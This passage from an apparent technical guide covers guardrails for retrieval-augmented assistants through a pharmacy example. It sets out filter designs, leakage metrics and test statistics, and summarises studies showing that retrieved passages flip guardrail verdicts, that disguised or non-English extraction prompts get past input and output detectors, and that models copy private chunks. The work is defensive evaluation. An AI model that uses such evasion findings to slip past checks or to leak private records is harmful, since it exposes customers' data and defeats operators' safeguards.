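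When the correct labels for intention and instructions differed, the models got both right in 6% to 53% of cases, depending on the model and dataset. Guessing at random would give 25%. The correct labels came from GPT-4.1's scores and thresholds that the researchers chose. In a sample of 200 texts, a majority of five human annotators agreed with these labels 82% of the time for wording, 84% for intention and 98% for instructions. Some of the models' apparent errors are therefore likely errors in the labels, but probably not most.

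An operator can run a similar test before relying on a policy. The pharmacy could collect pairs of passages about the same medicines, one acceptable and one not, and count how often the model labels both passages in a pair correctly. A model that labels passages by subject alone will give both the same label.

### Quotation and endorsement

Suppose the store also contains a page where a pharmacist writes, "Some people online say that taking both tablets is fine. It is not." The page repeats the forum post's claim to correct it. A check that detects the claim but misses the correction will block one of the most useful passages in the store.

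Philosophers distinguish between using words and mentioning them. *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech* (Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) measured how well language models make this distinction. The study paired hateful or misleading statements with replies that people had written to oppose them. When a reply only mentioned the harmful language, GPT-4 wrongly classified it as using that language in 20.0% of cases for hate speech and 23.4% for misinformation.

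The researchers also asked GPT-4 whether each reply was itself hateful or misleading. Its error rates were lower on this task, at 8.9% and 10.2%. It erred on 15.8% of the replies it had misjudged in the first task, compared with 4.5% of the others. It flagged 25.0% of the replies to misinformation that contained quotation marks, and 9.8% of those that did not.

Gligorić and colleagues improved GPT-4's results by explaining the distinction in the prompt, adding examples and telling the model to reason step by step. False alarms fell to 1.6% for hate speech and 4.2% for misinformation, while the share of harmful statements it caught fell by only about two percentage points for each. The pharmacy could add a similar line to its policy, stating that text may describe unsafe advice to warn against it.

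The problem persists in at least one model newer than GPT-4. In *SafePyramid*'s error analysis, Zhang, He and colleagues found that GPT-5.5 sometimes judged that a chatbot endorsed a claim when the chatbot had denied it or attributed it to someone else.

Attribution makes less difference for private information and copied text. If the assistant writes "According to a support ticket, Anna Hale has kidney disease", it has leaked her illness even though it named its source and didn't endorse the claim. Similarly, if the pharmacy's assistant puts the publisher's sentences in quotation marks, it is still reproducing the publisher's words. An instruction to excuse quotations should therefore apply only to rules about harmful advice.

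### Personal data

Detectors of personal data usually combine pattern matching with a trained model. Patterns find items with a fixed format, such as phone numbers, email addresses and customer numbers. For names and addresses, which have no fixed format, the model labels each word or phrase by what it appears to be, such as a person, place or date. The guardrail then blocks the text or replaces the detected items with placeholders.

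Suppose the ticket reads, "Anna Hale, customer 40718, phoned about her kidney disease." A working detector would change this to "NAME, customer NUMBER, phoned about her kidney disease." The illness remains, but most readers could no longer connect it with her. If the ticket had described her as "the head teacher at the village school", the detector might find nothing to replace, and anyone from the village would know who she was.

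The detector will also find personal data that nobody needs to hide. Leaflets often print the manufacturer's address and a phone number for reporting side effects, and a strict detector could remove the number a customer needs. If Anna Hale asks about her own ticket, the detector will still mask her name unless the operator connects it to information about who is asking.

NVIDIA lists masking personal data as a use of input checks, and notes in its tutorial that a safety model can also scan the retrieved data. However, the tutorial's sample configuration checks only the question and the answer. A developer who copied it would send the support ticket to the model unchecked.

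### Shared word sequences

To detect copying, a program can compare the answer with a protected text and look for runs of words that occur in both. It first converts both texts to lower case and removes the punctuation. Then it lists every sequence of $n$ consecutive words in each. Let $G_n(a)$ be the set of sequences in the answer $a$, and $G_n(s)$ the set in the source $s$. The overlap is the share of the answer's sequences that also occur in the source:

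$$O_n(a,s)=\frac{|G_n(a)\cap G_n(s)|}{|G_n(a)|}$$

Suppose the handbook contains this sentence of 16 words:

"Do not take this painkiller with blood pressure tablets unless your doctor checks your kidneys first."

The assistant answers with 15 words:

"Do not take this painkiller with blood pressure tablets until your doctor checks your kidneys."

With $n=5$, the answer contains 11 sequences. The two texts share their first nine words, which yield five matching sequences, from "do not take this painkiller" to "painkiller with blood pressure tablets". The next five sequences all contain "until", which isn't in the source, so none match. The last sequence, "your doctor checks your kidneys", matches. The overlap is 6/11, or 55%, so a guardrail with a threshold of, say, 30% would block the answer.

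Now suppose the assistant writes:

"If you are on blood pressure tablets, have a kidney test before you use this painkiller."

The advice is almost the same, but the longest shared run of words is "blood pressure tablets". Because that is only three words, no five-word sequence matches, and the overlap is zero.

Letting paraphrases through is right for the handbook, since the pharmacy objects only to repeating the publisher's wording, but it fails to protect the ticket. "Another customer, Hale, is being treated for a kidney condition" reveals her illness without sharing a five-word sequence with the ticket. The guard against copied sequences in the test by Liu and colleagues had the same weakness, because it stopped copying but still let facts out.

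A lightly edited copy escapes more easily when $n$ is large, because one changed word in the middle of a long passage breaks $n$ sequences. In the example above, the overlap falls to 2/8, or 25%, when $n$ is 8. But a small $n$ matches phrases that people share by coincidence or because they are discussing the same thing. Across the 1,826 pairs of statements and replies that Gligorić and colleagues collected, the longest shared run averaged 3.44 words, although the replies were written to oppose the statements. A guardrail that reacted to any three-word match would flag many such ordinary replies.

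The operator also has to mark which texts are protected, so that the check can separate the handbook from the leaflet. The system already holds the retrieved chunks and could easily compare the answer with all of them, but this would block good answers that quote the leaflet. The pharmacy wants customers to receive the leaflet's warnings in close to the original wording.

### Groundedness

A groundedness check tests whether the retrieved documents support the answer. It is meant to catch statements the model made up. NVIDIA's tutorial compares the answer with the retrieved chunks using AlignScore, a trained model that scores how well a context supports a claim.

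A common procedure is to split the answer into sentences $a_1,\dots,a_m$ and score each one against every chunk $c_j$. The check keeps the highest score for each sentence and averages the results:

$$G=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\max_j \, s(c_j,a_i)$$

Here $s(c_j,a_i)$ is a number between 0 and 1 for how strongly chunk $c_j$ supports sentence $a_i$.

Suppose the assistant's answer has one sentence from the leaflet, which scores 0.95, and one that accurately reports Anna Hale's illness, which scores 0.97, for an average of 0.96. A second answer follows the same leaflet sentence with "Please ask our pharmacist before you take both." If no chunk includes this recommendation, that sentence might score only 0.20, lowering the average to 0.58. With a threshold of 0.7, the check would pass the first answer, which leaks a customer's illness, and block the second, which refers the customer to a pharmacist.

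The numbers are invented, but the problem follows from the design. A secret copied accurately from the ticket is fully supported by its source, so the more faithfully the model repeats the ticket, the higher the answer scores. The formula also keeps only the highest score for each sentence, so "You can safely take both" counts as supported if the forum post supports it, even if the leaflet contradicts it.

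A groundedness check can still help with safety after another check has removed unwanted chunks. If the forum post never reaches the model, but the model gives the same bad advice from its training, the groundedness check could flag the advice because none of the remaining chunks support it.

### The pharmacy's texts under each check

The table shows what each check would probably do if the assistant copied one of the texts into its answer. The entries follow from the definitions and procedures above and are not test results. The last column matters as much as the others because the pharmacy needs the leaflet's text to pass the checks.

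| Check | Forum post | Support ticket | Handbook page | Leaflet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed list of hazards | Likely caught | Uncertain | Likely missed | May be blocked |
| Operator's written policy | Caught if a rule describes the advice | Caught if a rule covers named patients | Missed without the source text | Passed |
| Personal-data detector | Missed | Name and number caught | Missed | Phone number may be masked |
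| Word sequences from the handbook | Missed | Missed | Caught | Passed |
| Groundedness | Missed | Missed | Missed | Passed |

No single row covers all three unwanted texts. The pharmacy would need a written policy for the forum post, a personal-data detector for the ticket (possibly with a policy rule as a backup), and a word-sequence check for the handbook.

### How retrieved text can change a verdict

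The table assumes that a check's verdict depends only on the text it is supposed to judge. In a RAG system, the guardrail's prompt may also contain retrieved documents. She, Peterson and colleagues (2025) found in *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* that even harmless documents can change the verdict.

One study tested five guardrail models: Llama Guard 2, 3 and 4, and two general OpenAI models, gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, given the same kind of instructions. It took 6,795 harmful queries from seven existing collections and used keyword search to retrieve five English Wikipedia passages for each. Eight language models then answered the queries with these passages in their prompts, producing 54,179 responses.

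For the input check, each guardrail judged every query twice, once alone and once with the passages added. For the output check, it judged the same response twice, with and without the passages next to the query. She and colleagues call a change of verdict a flip. For an input guardrail $g$, a set of queries $X$, and $x_{\text{RAG}}$ as the query with its passages, the flip rate is

$$FR=\frac{|\{x\in X: g(x)\neq g(x_{\text{RAG}})\}|}{|X|}$$

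On average, the verdict flipped in 10.9% of input checks and 8.4% of output checks. Rates for individual guardrails ranged from 3% to 24% on input and from 5% to 15% on output. A guardrail that was stable on one type of check could be unstable on the other. For example, gpt-oss-20b was the second most stable of the five guardrails on input but the least stable on output.

A flip can correct a mistake or cause one. For the input checks, 72% of flips turned a right verdict into a wrong one. The responses had no known correct labels, so the researchers labelled 150 output flips by hand, 30 for each guardrail, and found that 64% went from right to wrong. This share ranged from 33% for Llama Guard 3 to 80% for Llama Guard 4. With a sample of this size, the true overall share could easily be several points higher or lower.

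The 72% alone doesn't show that the passages pushed verdicts in a particular direction, because if a guardrail is right 90% of the time and then changes its verdicts at random, 90% of the changes will be for the worse. In a further test with 1,569 harmless queries, input verdicts flipped in about 14% of cases, but only 33% of those flips were from right to wrong, and false alarms went down overall. Together, the two tests suggest that ordinary encyclopaedia text makes a query look safer, whether or not it is safe. The output checks showed no such clear tendency. Of the hand-labelled flips, which included 50 from the harmless queries, 46.5% went from safe to unsafe.

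Most of the effect appeared with a single passage, and adding up to ten increased it only slightly. Replacing the relevant passages with random ones reduced flips for some guardrails and increased them for others. Many flips also remained with a different search method. Removing a few passages or tuning the search is therefore unlikely to solve the problem.

She et al. tried two remedies. Having gpt-oss-120b reason longer reduced its flip rate by about 0.5 percentage points on input and 1.5 on output, but the smaller gpt-oss model often used up its token limit before reaching a verdict. Instructing the guardrails to ignore retrieved documents made flips rarer for three of the five guardrails on input and for all five on output. However, for four of the five guardrails on input, a larger share of the remaining flips went from right to wrong.

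An operator can avoid these flips by leaving the passages out of the guardrail's prompt, but then the passages go unchecked. Sending each chunk to the guardrail separately would keep it from influencing the verdict on the question or answer, but She and colleagues did not test this. Their flip rates also don't indicate how often a harm classifier would miss a chunk like the forum post, because the added passages were all benign and the guardrails were judging the text beside them. The earlier calculation on dilution suggests that a topic filter could also change its verdict when it reads a question together with five passages, but the study did not include topic filters, so their flip rate would have to be measured separately.

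## How leakage is measured

Four events have to occur in turn for unwanted text to leak through an answer. The system admits the user's question ($A$), the search supplies the unwanted chunk to the model ($R$), the model repeats the unwanted material ($M$), and the output check passes the answer ($O$). The probability of a leak is the product of four probabilities:

$$P(\text{leak})=P(A)\times P(R\mid A)\times P(M\mid A,R)\times P(O\mid A,R,M)$$

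The vertical bar means "given that", so each probability covers only the cases that got through the steps before it.

Take the pharmacy's forum post, with invented numbers. The topic filter admits every question about medicines, and 10% of those questions bring up the post. With the post in its prompt, the model repeats the unsafe advice 60% of the time, and the output check passes 90% of the answers that repeat it. The result is

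$$1\times 0.10\times 0.60\times 0.90=0.054$$

so 5.4% of questions about medicines end in a leak.

### Which probability a filter changes

An input check makes the system less likely to accept a question. Access control, which limits the documents the system may retrieve for each user, makes the model less likely to receive the chunk, as does a retrieval check. An instruction to leave out certain material makes the model less likely to repeat it. An output check acts on any unwanted content that remains in the answer.

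In the pharmacy example, a retrieval check that removed the post four times out of five would cut 0.10 to 0.02 and the leak rate to 1.08%. An output check that stopped four out of five of the answers that now get through would have the same effect. A topic filter would change nothing at any of the three checkpoints, because the question, the post and the answer are all about medicines. If an election leaflet were left in the document store by mistake, the same filter might let through only 5% of questions about politics, which would cut those leaks by 95%.

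The output check has to be measured on answers that come from chunks the retrieval check has missed, because both checks may miss the same content. If each check misses 20% of unsafe advice and their mistakes are independent, 4% gets past both, but if they miss the same friendly-sounding posts, 20% does. Multiplying miss rates measured separately gives 4% in either case.

Multiplying the rates for each stage can still estimate total leakage well when the stages have little influence on each other. In *LeakDojo*, Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2026) studied attacks on RAG systems and found that the share of new chunks retrieved times the share of questions that triggered a leak closely matched the total leakage.

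Leakage through the "view source" panel needs a separate calculation because it doesn't depend on the model repeating retrieved text in its answer. If the panel shows all retrieved chunks without filtering them, the forum post reaches the customer in 10% of cases.

### Leaks per question, conversation or document

The chance of a leak grows over a conversation. If each question has an independent probability $p$ of causing a leak, the probability of at least one leak in $n$ questions is $1-(1-p)^n$. At a rate of 5.4% per question, a customer who asks ten such questions has a 43% chance of receiving the bad advice at least once. Asking the same question ten times would add less risk, since the search would probably return the same chunks each time.

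Confusing these units can make a filter look better or worse than it is. In *Where Privacy Risk Lives in English-Source Multilingual RAG*, Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026) planted one invented personal detail in each of 100 English documents. They tried to extract each detail with three differently phrased questions in each of five languages. An input check screened the questions, and an output filter looked for email addresses, phone numbers and nine-digit identifiers.

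Forty of the documents contained a name or an address, which the output filter could not recognise. With only that filter running, questions in Swahili extracted the name or address from 17 of them. The input check blocked 76.7% of all Swahili questions. At that rate, adding it would have cut the number of leaking documents from 17 to about four, but seven still leaked.

Li and colleagues conclude that the overall block rate overstates the protection of the documents that actually leak. However, the block rate counts individual questions, while the other figure counts documents, each of which had three chances to leak. If each question had an independent 23.3% chance of getting through, at least one would do so for 55% of documents. The repeated tries could explain the whole gap, so the test doesn't show that the check was worse at stopping the dangerous questions. Still, an operator who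 read "76.7% blocked" as "76.7% of documents protected" would greatly overestimate the protection.

### Measuring copied wording

The simplest measure of a verbatim leak is whether the answer contains at least $n$ consecutive words or tokens from the protected source. Researchers report the share of answers with such a match, whereas the overlap score in the previous section gives the share of sequences within one answer that match.

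The choice of $n$ can greatly change the result. The near-copy of the handbook sentence, which replaced "unless" with "until", shares its first nine words with the original. It counts as copying if $n$ is 5 but not if $n$ is 10. When Liu and colleagues tried to extract text from an unguarded system, one model copied at least 5 tokens in 93.8% of cases, at least 10 in 85.9%, and at least 20 in 64.1%. A report of "no copying" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing $n$. Even a small $n$ misses paraphrases and two-word secrets, such as a name.

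ROUGE-L recall tolerates small edits. It finds the longest list of words that appear in both texts in the same order, even with other words in between, and divides its length by the length of the source:

$$R_L(a,s)=\frac{\text{LCS}(a,s)}{|s|}$$

Here $\text{LCS}(a,s)$ is the number of words in the longest common subsequence of the answer $a$ and the source $s$. The near-copy keeps 14 of the handbook sentence's 16 words in order, so it scores 14/16, or 0.88. The full rewording, which advises a kidney test before using the painkiller, keeps only "blood pressure tablets" and scores 3/16, or 0.19. In LeakDojo, Zhang and colleagues counted a leak when an answer scored above 0.5 against any retrieved chunk.

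That threshold suits attempts to copy whole chunks, but it can miss a serious leak of one sentence. If the support ticket fills a 200-word chunk and the answer repeats only the 12 words that describe Anna Hale's illness, the score could be as low as 0.06. Long answers can score too high, because some of their many common words will match the source by chance.

Length affects other word-matching measures too. Liu and colleagues compared several automatic scores with people's ratings of how much source content an answer disclosed. The share of the source's words found in the answer had a rank correlation of 0.87 with the ratings, where 1 means identical rankings. But answer length alone had a correlation of 0.84, and adjusting for length lowered the first correlation to 0.46. Longer answers may well disclose more, but a defence can also appear to reduce leaks simply by making answers shorter.

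### Measuring personal data and facts

For personal data, a tester can list the names, addresses and numbers in the store and count how many appear in answers. Li and colleagues did this with exact matching that ignored case. The method takes little effort and can be repeated easily, but it misses nicknames, spellings in another alphabet, and descriptions such as "the head teacher at the village school". It can also count harmless text, such as the manufacturer's phone number or a name that the customer typed into the question.

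Leaks need to be counted separately for each type of detail, because a combined rate can hide large differences between types. With the output filter alone, English questions extracted details from 35 of the 100 documents. None of the 60 documents containing an email address, phone number or nine-digit identifier leaked it, but 35 of the 40 names and addresses leaked.

Identifier counts also don't show what an answer discloses about a person. "Anna Hale is a customer" and "Anna Hale has kidney disease" contain the same name. To measure fact leaks, a tester plants facts in the documents and checks which of them a reader could learn from the answers:

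$$\text{fact recall}=\frac{\text{planted facts recovered}}{\text{planted facts}}$$

If the ticket contains Anna Hale's illness, the date of her appointment and her doctor's name, and a conversation reveals the first two, fact recall is 2/3, or 67%.

Scoring leaks is harder than planting the content to be leaked. A program that searches for the exact phrase "kidney disease" will miss "kidney condition". Liu and colleagues compared exact matching with human ratings and found that it detected only 51.8% of the answers in which people saw some recovery of the source's content. It rarely flagged answers in which people saw none.

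An answer may contain a fact from the document because the model learned it in training or guessed it. To account for this, a tester can remove the document from the store and ask the same questions again. If the fact appears in 40% of answers with the document and 15% without it, retrieval accounts for only the difference of 25 percentage points. Invented facts mostly avoid this problem, since no training data contains them.

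Source linkage measures whether someone could tell which document an answer came from. A program ranks all candidate documents by their similarity to the answer, and the tester counts how often the true source comes first. With 192 documents, random guessing would succeed 0.5% of the time.

Random guessing is too easy a comparison. In Liu and colleagues' test on Wikipedia articles, embeddings of an unguarded model's answers identified the source every time, but embeddings of the questions alone did so 97.5% of the time, so by this measure the answers added very little. For scientific papers, the answers identified the source in 40.0% of cases and the questions in 27.5%, so the answers added more. Linkage also doesn't measure how much of a document leaked.

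A related test measures whether an attacker can tell if a particular document is in the store. Arzanipour and colleagues define it as a game in which a coin toss decides whether the document is present, and the attacker sees an answer and guesses whether the document is there. Random guessing would be right half the time. This matters for the pharmacy if the existence of a ticket reveals that somebody is a customer, even when the assistant repeats none of the ticket's text.

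### Human and model judgments, and refusals

People can recognise a paraphrase or an indirect description that word matching misses. To reduce bias in their ratings, a tester can hide which system wrote each answer and mix in answers paired with the wrong source. Liu and colleagues had two people rate 144 correctly matched pairs and 48 mismatched ones. The raters agreed on how much content the answer disclosed in 95.3% of pairs, and on how closely it followed the source's wording in 88.0%. They saw no disclosure in any mismatched pair.

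Human rating is slow, so testers often use a language model to rate thousands of answers instead. Like a guardrail, the model can confuse a quoted claim with an endorsed one or change its rating when given extra documents. Testers should therefore have people rate a random sample of the same answers, including some that the model passed as clean, because checking only the flagged answers would reveal false alarms but not misses.

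Refusal rate is the share of questions that the assistant declines to answer. It is easy to collect but can be misleading, because an assistant that refuses everything scores 100%, and a refusal can itself leak content, as in "I can't share details of Anna Hale and her kidney disease."

The table shows several measures for three possible answers. It compares the near-copy with the handbook sentence and the other two with the ticket's sentence, "Anna Hale, customer 40718, phoned about her kidney disease."

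| Answer | Run of five words | ROUGE-L recall | Full name | Illness disclosed, by human judgment | Refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near-copy of the handbook sentence | Yes | 0.88 | No | No | No |
| "Another customer, Hale, is being treated for a kidney condition." | No | 0.22 | No | Yes | No |
| "I can't share details of Anna Hale and her kidney disease." | No | 0.56 | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Only the human judgment identifies the second answer as a leak, and it misses the copied handbook sentence because that sentence concerns a different rule. A test needs at least one measure for each kind of material the operator wants to withhold.

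### What published studies have measured

Most research on protecting RAG systems does not use leaked text as its main measure. Liu and colleagues searched the literature up to July 17, 2026, and found 118 papers that tested a defence on a RAG system. Thirty-two trained annotators classified the papers by main measure, with two people reading each paper.

| Main measure | Papers |
|---|---|
| Source wording in the output | 8 |
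| Personal identifiers in the output | 6 |
| Reconstruction of documents by another route, such as from stored embeddings | 7 |
| A mathematical privacy bound or statistical proxy | 6 |
| Blocked retrieval or blocked answers | 26 |
| Detection that a system used a particular collection | 18 |
| Resistance to tampering, or correct tracing of sources | 47 |

The top three rows cover the 21 papers (17.8% of the total) whose main measure was disclosure or reconstruction. Only 14 of those 21 (12% of the total) scored what the user receives.

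The 47 papers in the last row mostly study planted documents and hidden instructions, topics that don't particularly call for measuring secrecy. Without them, the 21 papers make up 30% of the rest. Papers are classified by their main measure, which leaves out any paper that reports leaked text as a secondary measure. The search was probably incomplete. Liu and colleagues estimate from a sample of rejected records that it missed about 27 qualifying papers, with a very wide margin of error.

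The kind of method a paper proposes is a poor guide to what the method protects against. Thirty-nine papers propose methods that rewrite or summarise the retrieved text before the model reads it, and their main measures fall into six of the seven rows. An operator who reads that such a method "protects" a RAG system can't tell whether it stops copying, hides names or resists tampering.

These papers often limited the attacker as well. Fifty-one allowed a single question, 31 used a fixed set of questions, and 25 had no interactive questioning. Only 11 let an attacker ask several questions and adapt them to the replies. Allowing more questions can make a large difference. In the test system built by Liu and colleagues, an attacker recovered 3.3% of the hidden facts after one question and 48.3% after three.

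The documents were often unsuitable too. The most common collections were Natural Questions, HotpotQA and MS MARCO, which appeared in 35, 31 and 28 papers. All three are general question-answering datasets with little sensitive text, so a system that retrieves from them has few secrets to leak. The Enron emails, the most common collection of real private correspondence, appeared in 12 papers.

Of the 118 papers, 108 reported that their defence improved protection. In nearly all of them, researchers tested their own defence against attacks they had set up themselves, and 72 papers gave single figures with no adequate estimate of uncertainty. These results are weak evidence that the defences would work elsewhere.

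### Designing a test for a topic filter

A test of a topic filter has to vary the subject of passages separately from whether they are acceptable. If all the unwanted passages are about politics and all the acceptable ones are about medicines, the filter will separate them perfectly by subject alone.

The pharmacy could avoid this by planting unsafe advice, invented personal data and protected wording in documents on both permitted and denied subjects. It would also need acceptable documents on both kinds of subject. The table shows what each kind of check should do if it works as designed.

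| Passage | Topic filter | Content-level check |
|---|---|---|
| Unwanted, about medicines | Passes | Blocks |
| Acceptable, about medicines | Passes | Passes |
| Unwanted, about politics | Blocks | Blocks |
| Acceptable, about politics | Blocks | Passes |

The comparison between the first two rows matters most. If the filter blocks 12% of unwanted passages about medicines but also blocks 12% of acceptable ones, it isn't detecting the unwanted material at all. Matched pairs, like those suggested for testing a written policy, make the comparison sharper, especially if the two passages differ by only one sentence.

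The tester first runs the questions with no filter to get a baseline leak rate. A leak rate of 1% with a filter is a large improvement if the baseline was 40%, but almost none if it was 1.2%. A baseline also reveals weak attacks, against which any defence would look good. Liu and colleagues describe an attack on clinical notes that recovered almost nothing even from an undefended system, because the attacker's tool handled medical text badly.

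Filters at the input, retrieval and output stages can each be on or off, which gives eight combinations. The tester should also do a run in which the filters record their verdicts but block nothing, so that later stages still produce results and the tester can see which filter would have stopped each leak. A run with blocking on is also necessary, because removing one chunk may cause the model to rely on another.

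**Users.** Some test users should ask ordinary questions like the pharmacy customer's. Others should adapt their questions to the replies, up to a fixed number of turns. Their prior knowledge also matters. Arzanipour and colleagues distinguish attackers by their access to the system's internals and by their prior knowledge of its data. Visitors to the pharmacy's website have no access to the internals, but a neighbour who knows Anna Hale's name starts with more information than a stranger. Li and colleagues simulated attackers who knew a detail such as a ticket number or project name.

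Li and colleagues' test results for names and addresses show why testing in English alone isn't enough. Each row gives the number of leaking documents out of 40.

| Language of the questions | Output filter only | Input check added |
|---|---|---|
| English | 35 | 0 |
| Chinese | 25 | 0 |
| German | 31 | 0 |
| Arabic | 30 | 3 |
| Swahili | 17 | 7 |

Swahili had the fewest leaks before the input check and the most after it. The check eliminated the leaks in English, so a test only in English would have missed the leaks that remained in Swahili.

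The table can't be used to rank the languages, because one small model, Qwen2.5-7B, translated the questions, judged them and wrote the answers. Its translations were often poor. Between 43% and 67% of the direct requests in Chinese, German and Swahili were fragments of under 30 characters. A poor translation could make a question less likely to retrieve the document and harder to recognise as an extraction attempt. The pharmacy should have native speakers write its test questions.

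All the questions in that test were extraction attempts, so it could not measure false alarms. When Li and colleagues tried a judge from another model family, it blocked 1,498 of the 1,500 questions. Without also testing it on harmless questions, we can't tell whether this judge is excellent at recognizing extraction attempts or blocks nearly everything.

The pharmacy should therefore run a set of real customer questions through every configuration and count both the blocked questions and the answers that became wrong or incomplete. Word matching can mislead here too. In one comparison by Liu and colleagues, the same model with the same retrieved text scored 18.9 for answer quality when it wrote freely and 46.8 when told to be brief. The free answers contained more of the correct information but scored lower because of their extra words.

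The tester should set all thresholds on one group of documents and measure leaks on another, since a threshold tuned on the test documents will seem more effective than it is. For attacks that extract text, Xu and colleagues recommend reporting the share of content recovered and the number of questions it took, along with the attacker's access, answer quality, delay and uncertainty. Even a complete report doesn't give the leak rate customers will experience, which also depends on how much unwanted material the real document store contains and how often people ask about it.

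### What a result of zero leaks means

Suppose the pharmacy asks 200 test questions and finds no leaks. If the true leak rate is $p$ and the trials are independent, the probability of this result is $(1-p)^{200}$. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

$$(1-p)^{200}=0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p=1-0.05^{1/200}\approx 0.015$$

The result is therefore compatible with a true leak rate of about 1.5%. At that rate, an assistant that answers 10,000 similar questions a month would leak about 150 times. When no trial leaks, the upper bound on the leak rate is roughly 3 divided by the number of trials, so lowering it to 0.1% takes about 3,000 trials without a leak.

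Small tests give a much higher upper bound on the leak rate. Li and colleagues found no leaks from 40 documents in English, Chinese and German with both checks running. They reported an upper bound of 6.3% rather than a rate of zero. Their formula differs slightly from the one above, which gives 7.2%.

The 200 trials also have to be independent. If the pharmacy asks ten versions of a question about each of 20 documents, the versions for the same document may succeed or fail together. If all ten always have the same outcome, the test has only 20 independent trials and the bound rises to 14%. Adding documents is then more useful than adding wordings.

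Finally, the bound assumes that the measure detects every leak. If the pharmacy scores its answers by exact matching, and that method catches only 51.8% of leaks, as it did in the comparison with human raters, the 1.5% bound covers only detected leaks. Dividing by 0.518 gives an upper bound of about 2.9% for all leaks.

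## Why a check on the generated answer misses copied material

A RAG system works well when its model stays close to the retrieved text, but this also carries unwanted text into answers. An output check has to distinguish permitted from forbidden repetition, often using only the finished answer.

### Why models repeat retrieved text

The prompt usually tells the model to rely on the retrieved text. An, Zhang and Dredze (2025), in *RAG LLMs are Not Safer*, give a typical instruction: "You should only use the following documents." A model that follows it has to take its facts from the retrieved chunks, and copying a sentence is the surest way to keep its facts intact. If a painkiller's leaflet sets a limit of six tablets in 24 hours, any rewording could introduce a mistake.

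Developers also reward closeness to the source. Faithfulness scores, like the groundedness scores described earlier, measure how much of an answer the retrieved text supports, so copied sentences score well. Microsoft's documentation, as of June 2025, also describes a groundedness filter that blocks an answer when it detects unsupported text.

None of this distinguishes the pharmacy's leaflet from its support ticket. Both are in the prompt as material for the answer, and unless the developer has labeled them, the model can tell them apart only by their contents.

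Zeng, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *The Good and The Bad*, were among the first to measure how much text can leak this way. They built one system on 500,000 emails from the energy company Enron and another on 200,000 conversations between patients and doctors. Each search returned two documents. The researchers sent 250 prompts designed to extract documents and counted how many produced at least 20 tokens copied directly from a retrieved document. With GPT-3.5-turbo, 116 prompts succeeded on the emails and 115 on the medical conversations, about 46% in each case. When the prompts targeted conversations about particular diseases, 183 of 250 succeeded.

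These rates don't apply to ordinary customers. In a follow-up test with a small Llama model, extraction was low when the prompts didn't ask the model to reproduce text. Retrieving four documents instead of one didn't add much leakage, perhaps because the model tended to reproduce part of only one of them. Zeng and colleagues also found that models were much less likely to reproduce private data from their training when the prompt contained retrieved text. That fits the explanation above, since a model that draws on retrieved text relies less on what it memorised.

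### Extraction tests on newer models

In LeakDojo, published in May 2026, Zhang and colleagues compared six published attacks under the same conditions. The four document collections were scientific abstracts, medical texts, financial posts and the Enron emails. They report testing fourteen models but list fifteen. The attacker could ask 200 questions per attack and saw only the system's answers.

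They measured each attack in four ways. Retrieval coverage is the number of different chunks that the search returned over the whole attack, divided by the highest number possible. The trigger rate is the share of questions whose answer reproduced a retrieved chunk, by the ROUGE-L threshold of 0.5 described earlier. Total leakage counts each leaked chunk once, however often it appears:

$$\text{total leakage}=\frac{\left|\,L_1\cup L_2\cup\dots\cup L_N\,\right|}{k\,N}$$

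Here $L_i$ is the set of chunks that answer $i$ leaked, $N$ is the number of questions and $k$ is the number of chunks per search. With 200 questions and five chunks each, at most 1,000 different chunks can leak, so a score of 72.3% would mean that 723 did. The fourth measure, the recovery rate, is calculated only for successful questions and is the share of a chunk that the answer copied in unbroken runs of at least 50 tokens. It was often above 90%. Models tended either to copy whole chunks or to refuse, which also explains why changing the ROUGE-L threshold between 0.3 and 0.9 usually had little effect on the results.

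The table shows results on the Enron emails for the six models that Zhang and colleagues studied most closely, averaged over three versions of the RAG system. RAG-Thief is another attack from 2024.

| Model | Retrieval coverage, attack by Zeng and colleagues | Total leakage, same attack | Total leakage, RAG-Thief | Highest leakage from any of the six |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 87.4% | 72.3% | 44.4% | 88.3% |
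| GPT-5.1 | 87.0% | 69.5% | 3.3% | 83.2% |
| o4-mini | 83.3% | 20.7% | 28.4% | 73.7% |
| Qwen3 8B | 85.5% | 10.4% | 64.1% | 70.2% |
| Qwen3 235B | 87.1% | 0.5% | 65.3% | 65.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 85.7% | 0.1% | 64.4% | 64.4% |

With the first attack, the search retrieved about the same number of emails for every model, so the large differences in leakage come from how the models handled those emails. But the ranking of the models by leakage nearly reverses with RAG-Thief. An operator who tested DeepSeek-V3 with only the first attack would think it leaked almost nothing, and every model in the table leaked more than 60% under at least one attack. All six models predate 2026, so an operator would have to repeat the test for a newer model.

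Zhang and colleagues found that models that follow instructions better also tend to leak more. Across a small number of models, the trigger rate had a correlation of 0.58 with a standard instruction-following score, so instruction following accounts for roughly a third of the variation in trigger rate. This makes sense because an attacker's request is also an instruction.

They also found a positive correlation between leakage and faithfulness across six models and three of the collections. Part of this correlation comes from the summariser, a component that cuts the retrieved chunks down to the passages relevant to the question before the model reads them. The model can't copy the removed text or use it to support its answer. For Gemma 3 27B on the financial posts, adding a summariser reduced total leakage from 39.2% to 8.5% and faithfulness from 89.6% to 78.5%.

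A model can be faithful to a source without copying it. Without a summariser or other additions, Qwen2.5 14B had the highest faithfulness of the six models on the scientific abstracts, at 91.0%, but leaked only 3.1% of the maximum. For the pharmacy, a model that reported sources accurately in its own words would solve the problem with the handbook page but not the problem with the ticket.

### What the detectors stopped

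Zhang and colleagues then added two detectors. The input detector used a language model to judge whether each question was an extraction attempt and to remove the suspicious part. The output detector used a program to compare the answer with the retrieved text, and replaced the answer with a warning if the two were too similar. The researchers also wrote two new attack instructions that presented the extraction as a harmless task.

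The next table gives the range of total leakage across the six attacks on the financial posts, with DeepSeek-V3 as the model. The last column shows the same attacks with the first of the two disguises. Prompt Guard is Meta's detector for malicious instructions.

| Defence | Original attacks | Disguised attacks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.3–57.5% | not reported |
| Input detector | 0.2–2.0% | 11.3–51.7% |
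| Input and output detectors | 0.0% (five attacks) | 3.2–22.3% |
| Prompt Guard 2 | 0.1–12.4% | 10.1–52.1% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 7.3–56.8% | 11.3–58.5% |

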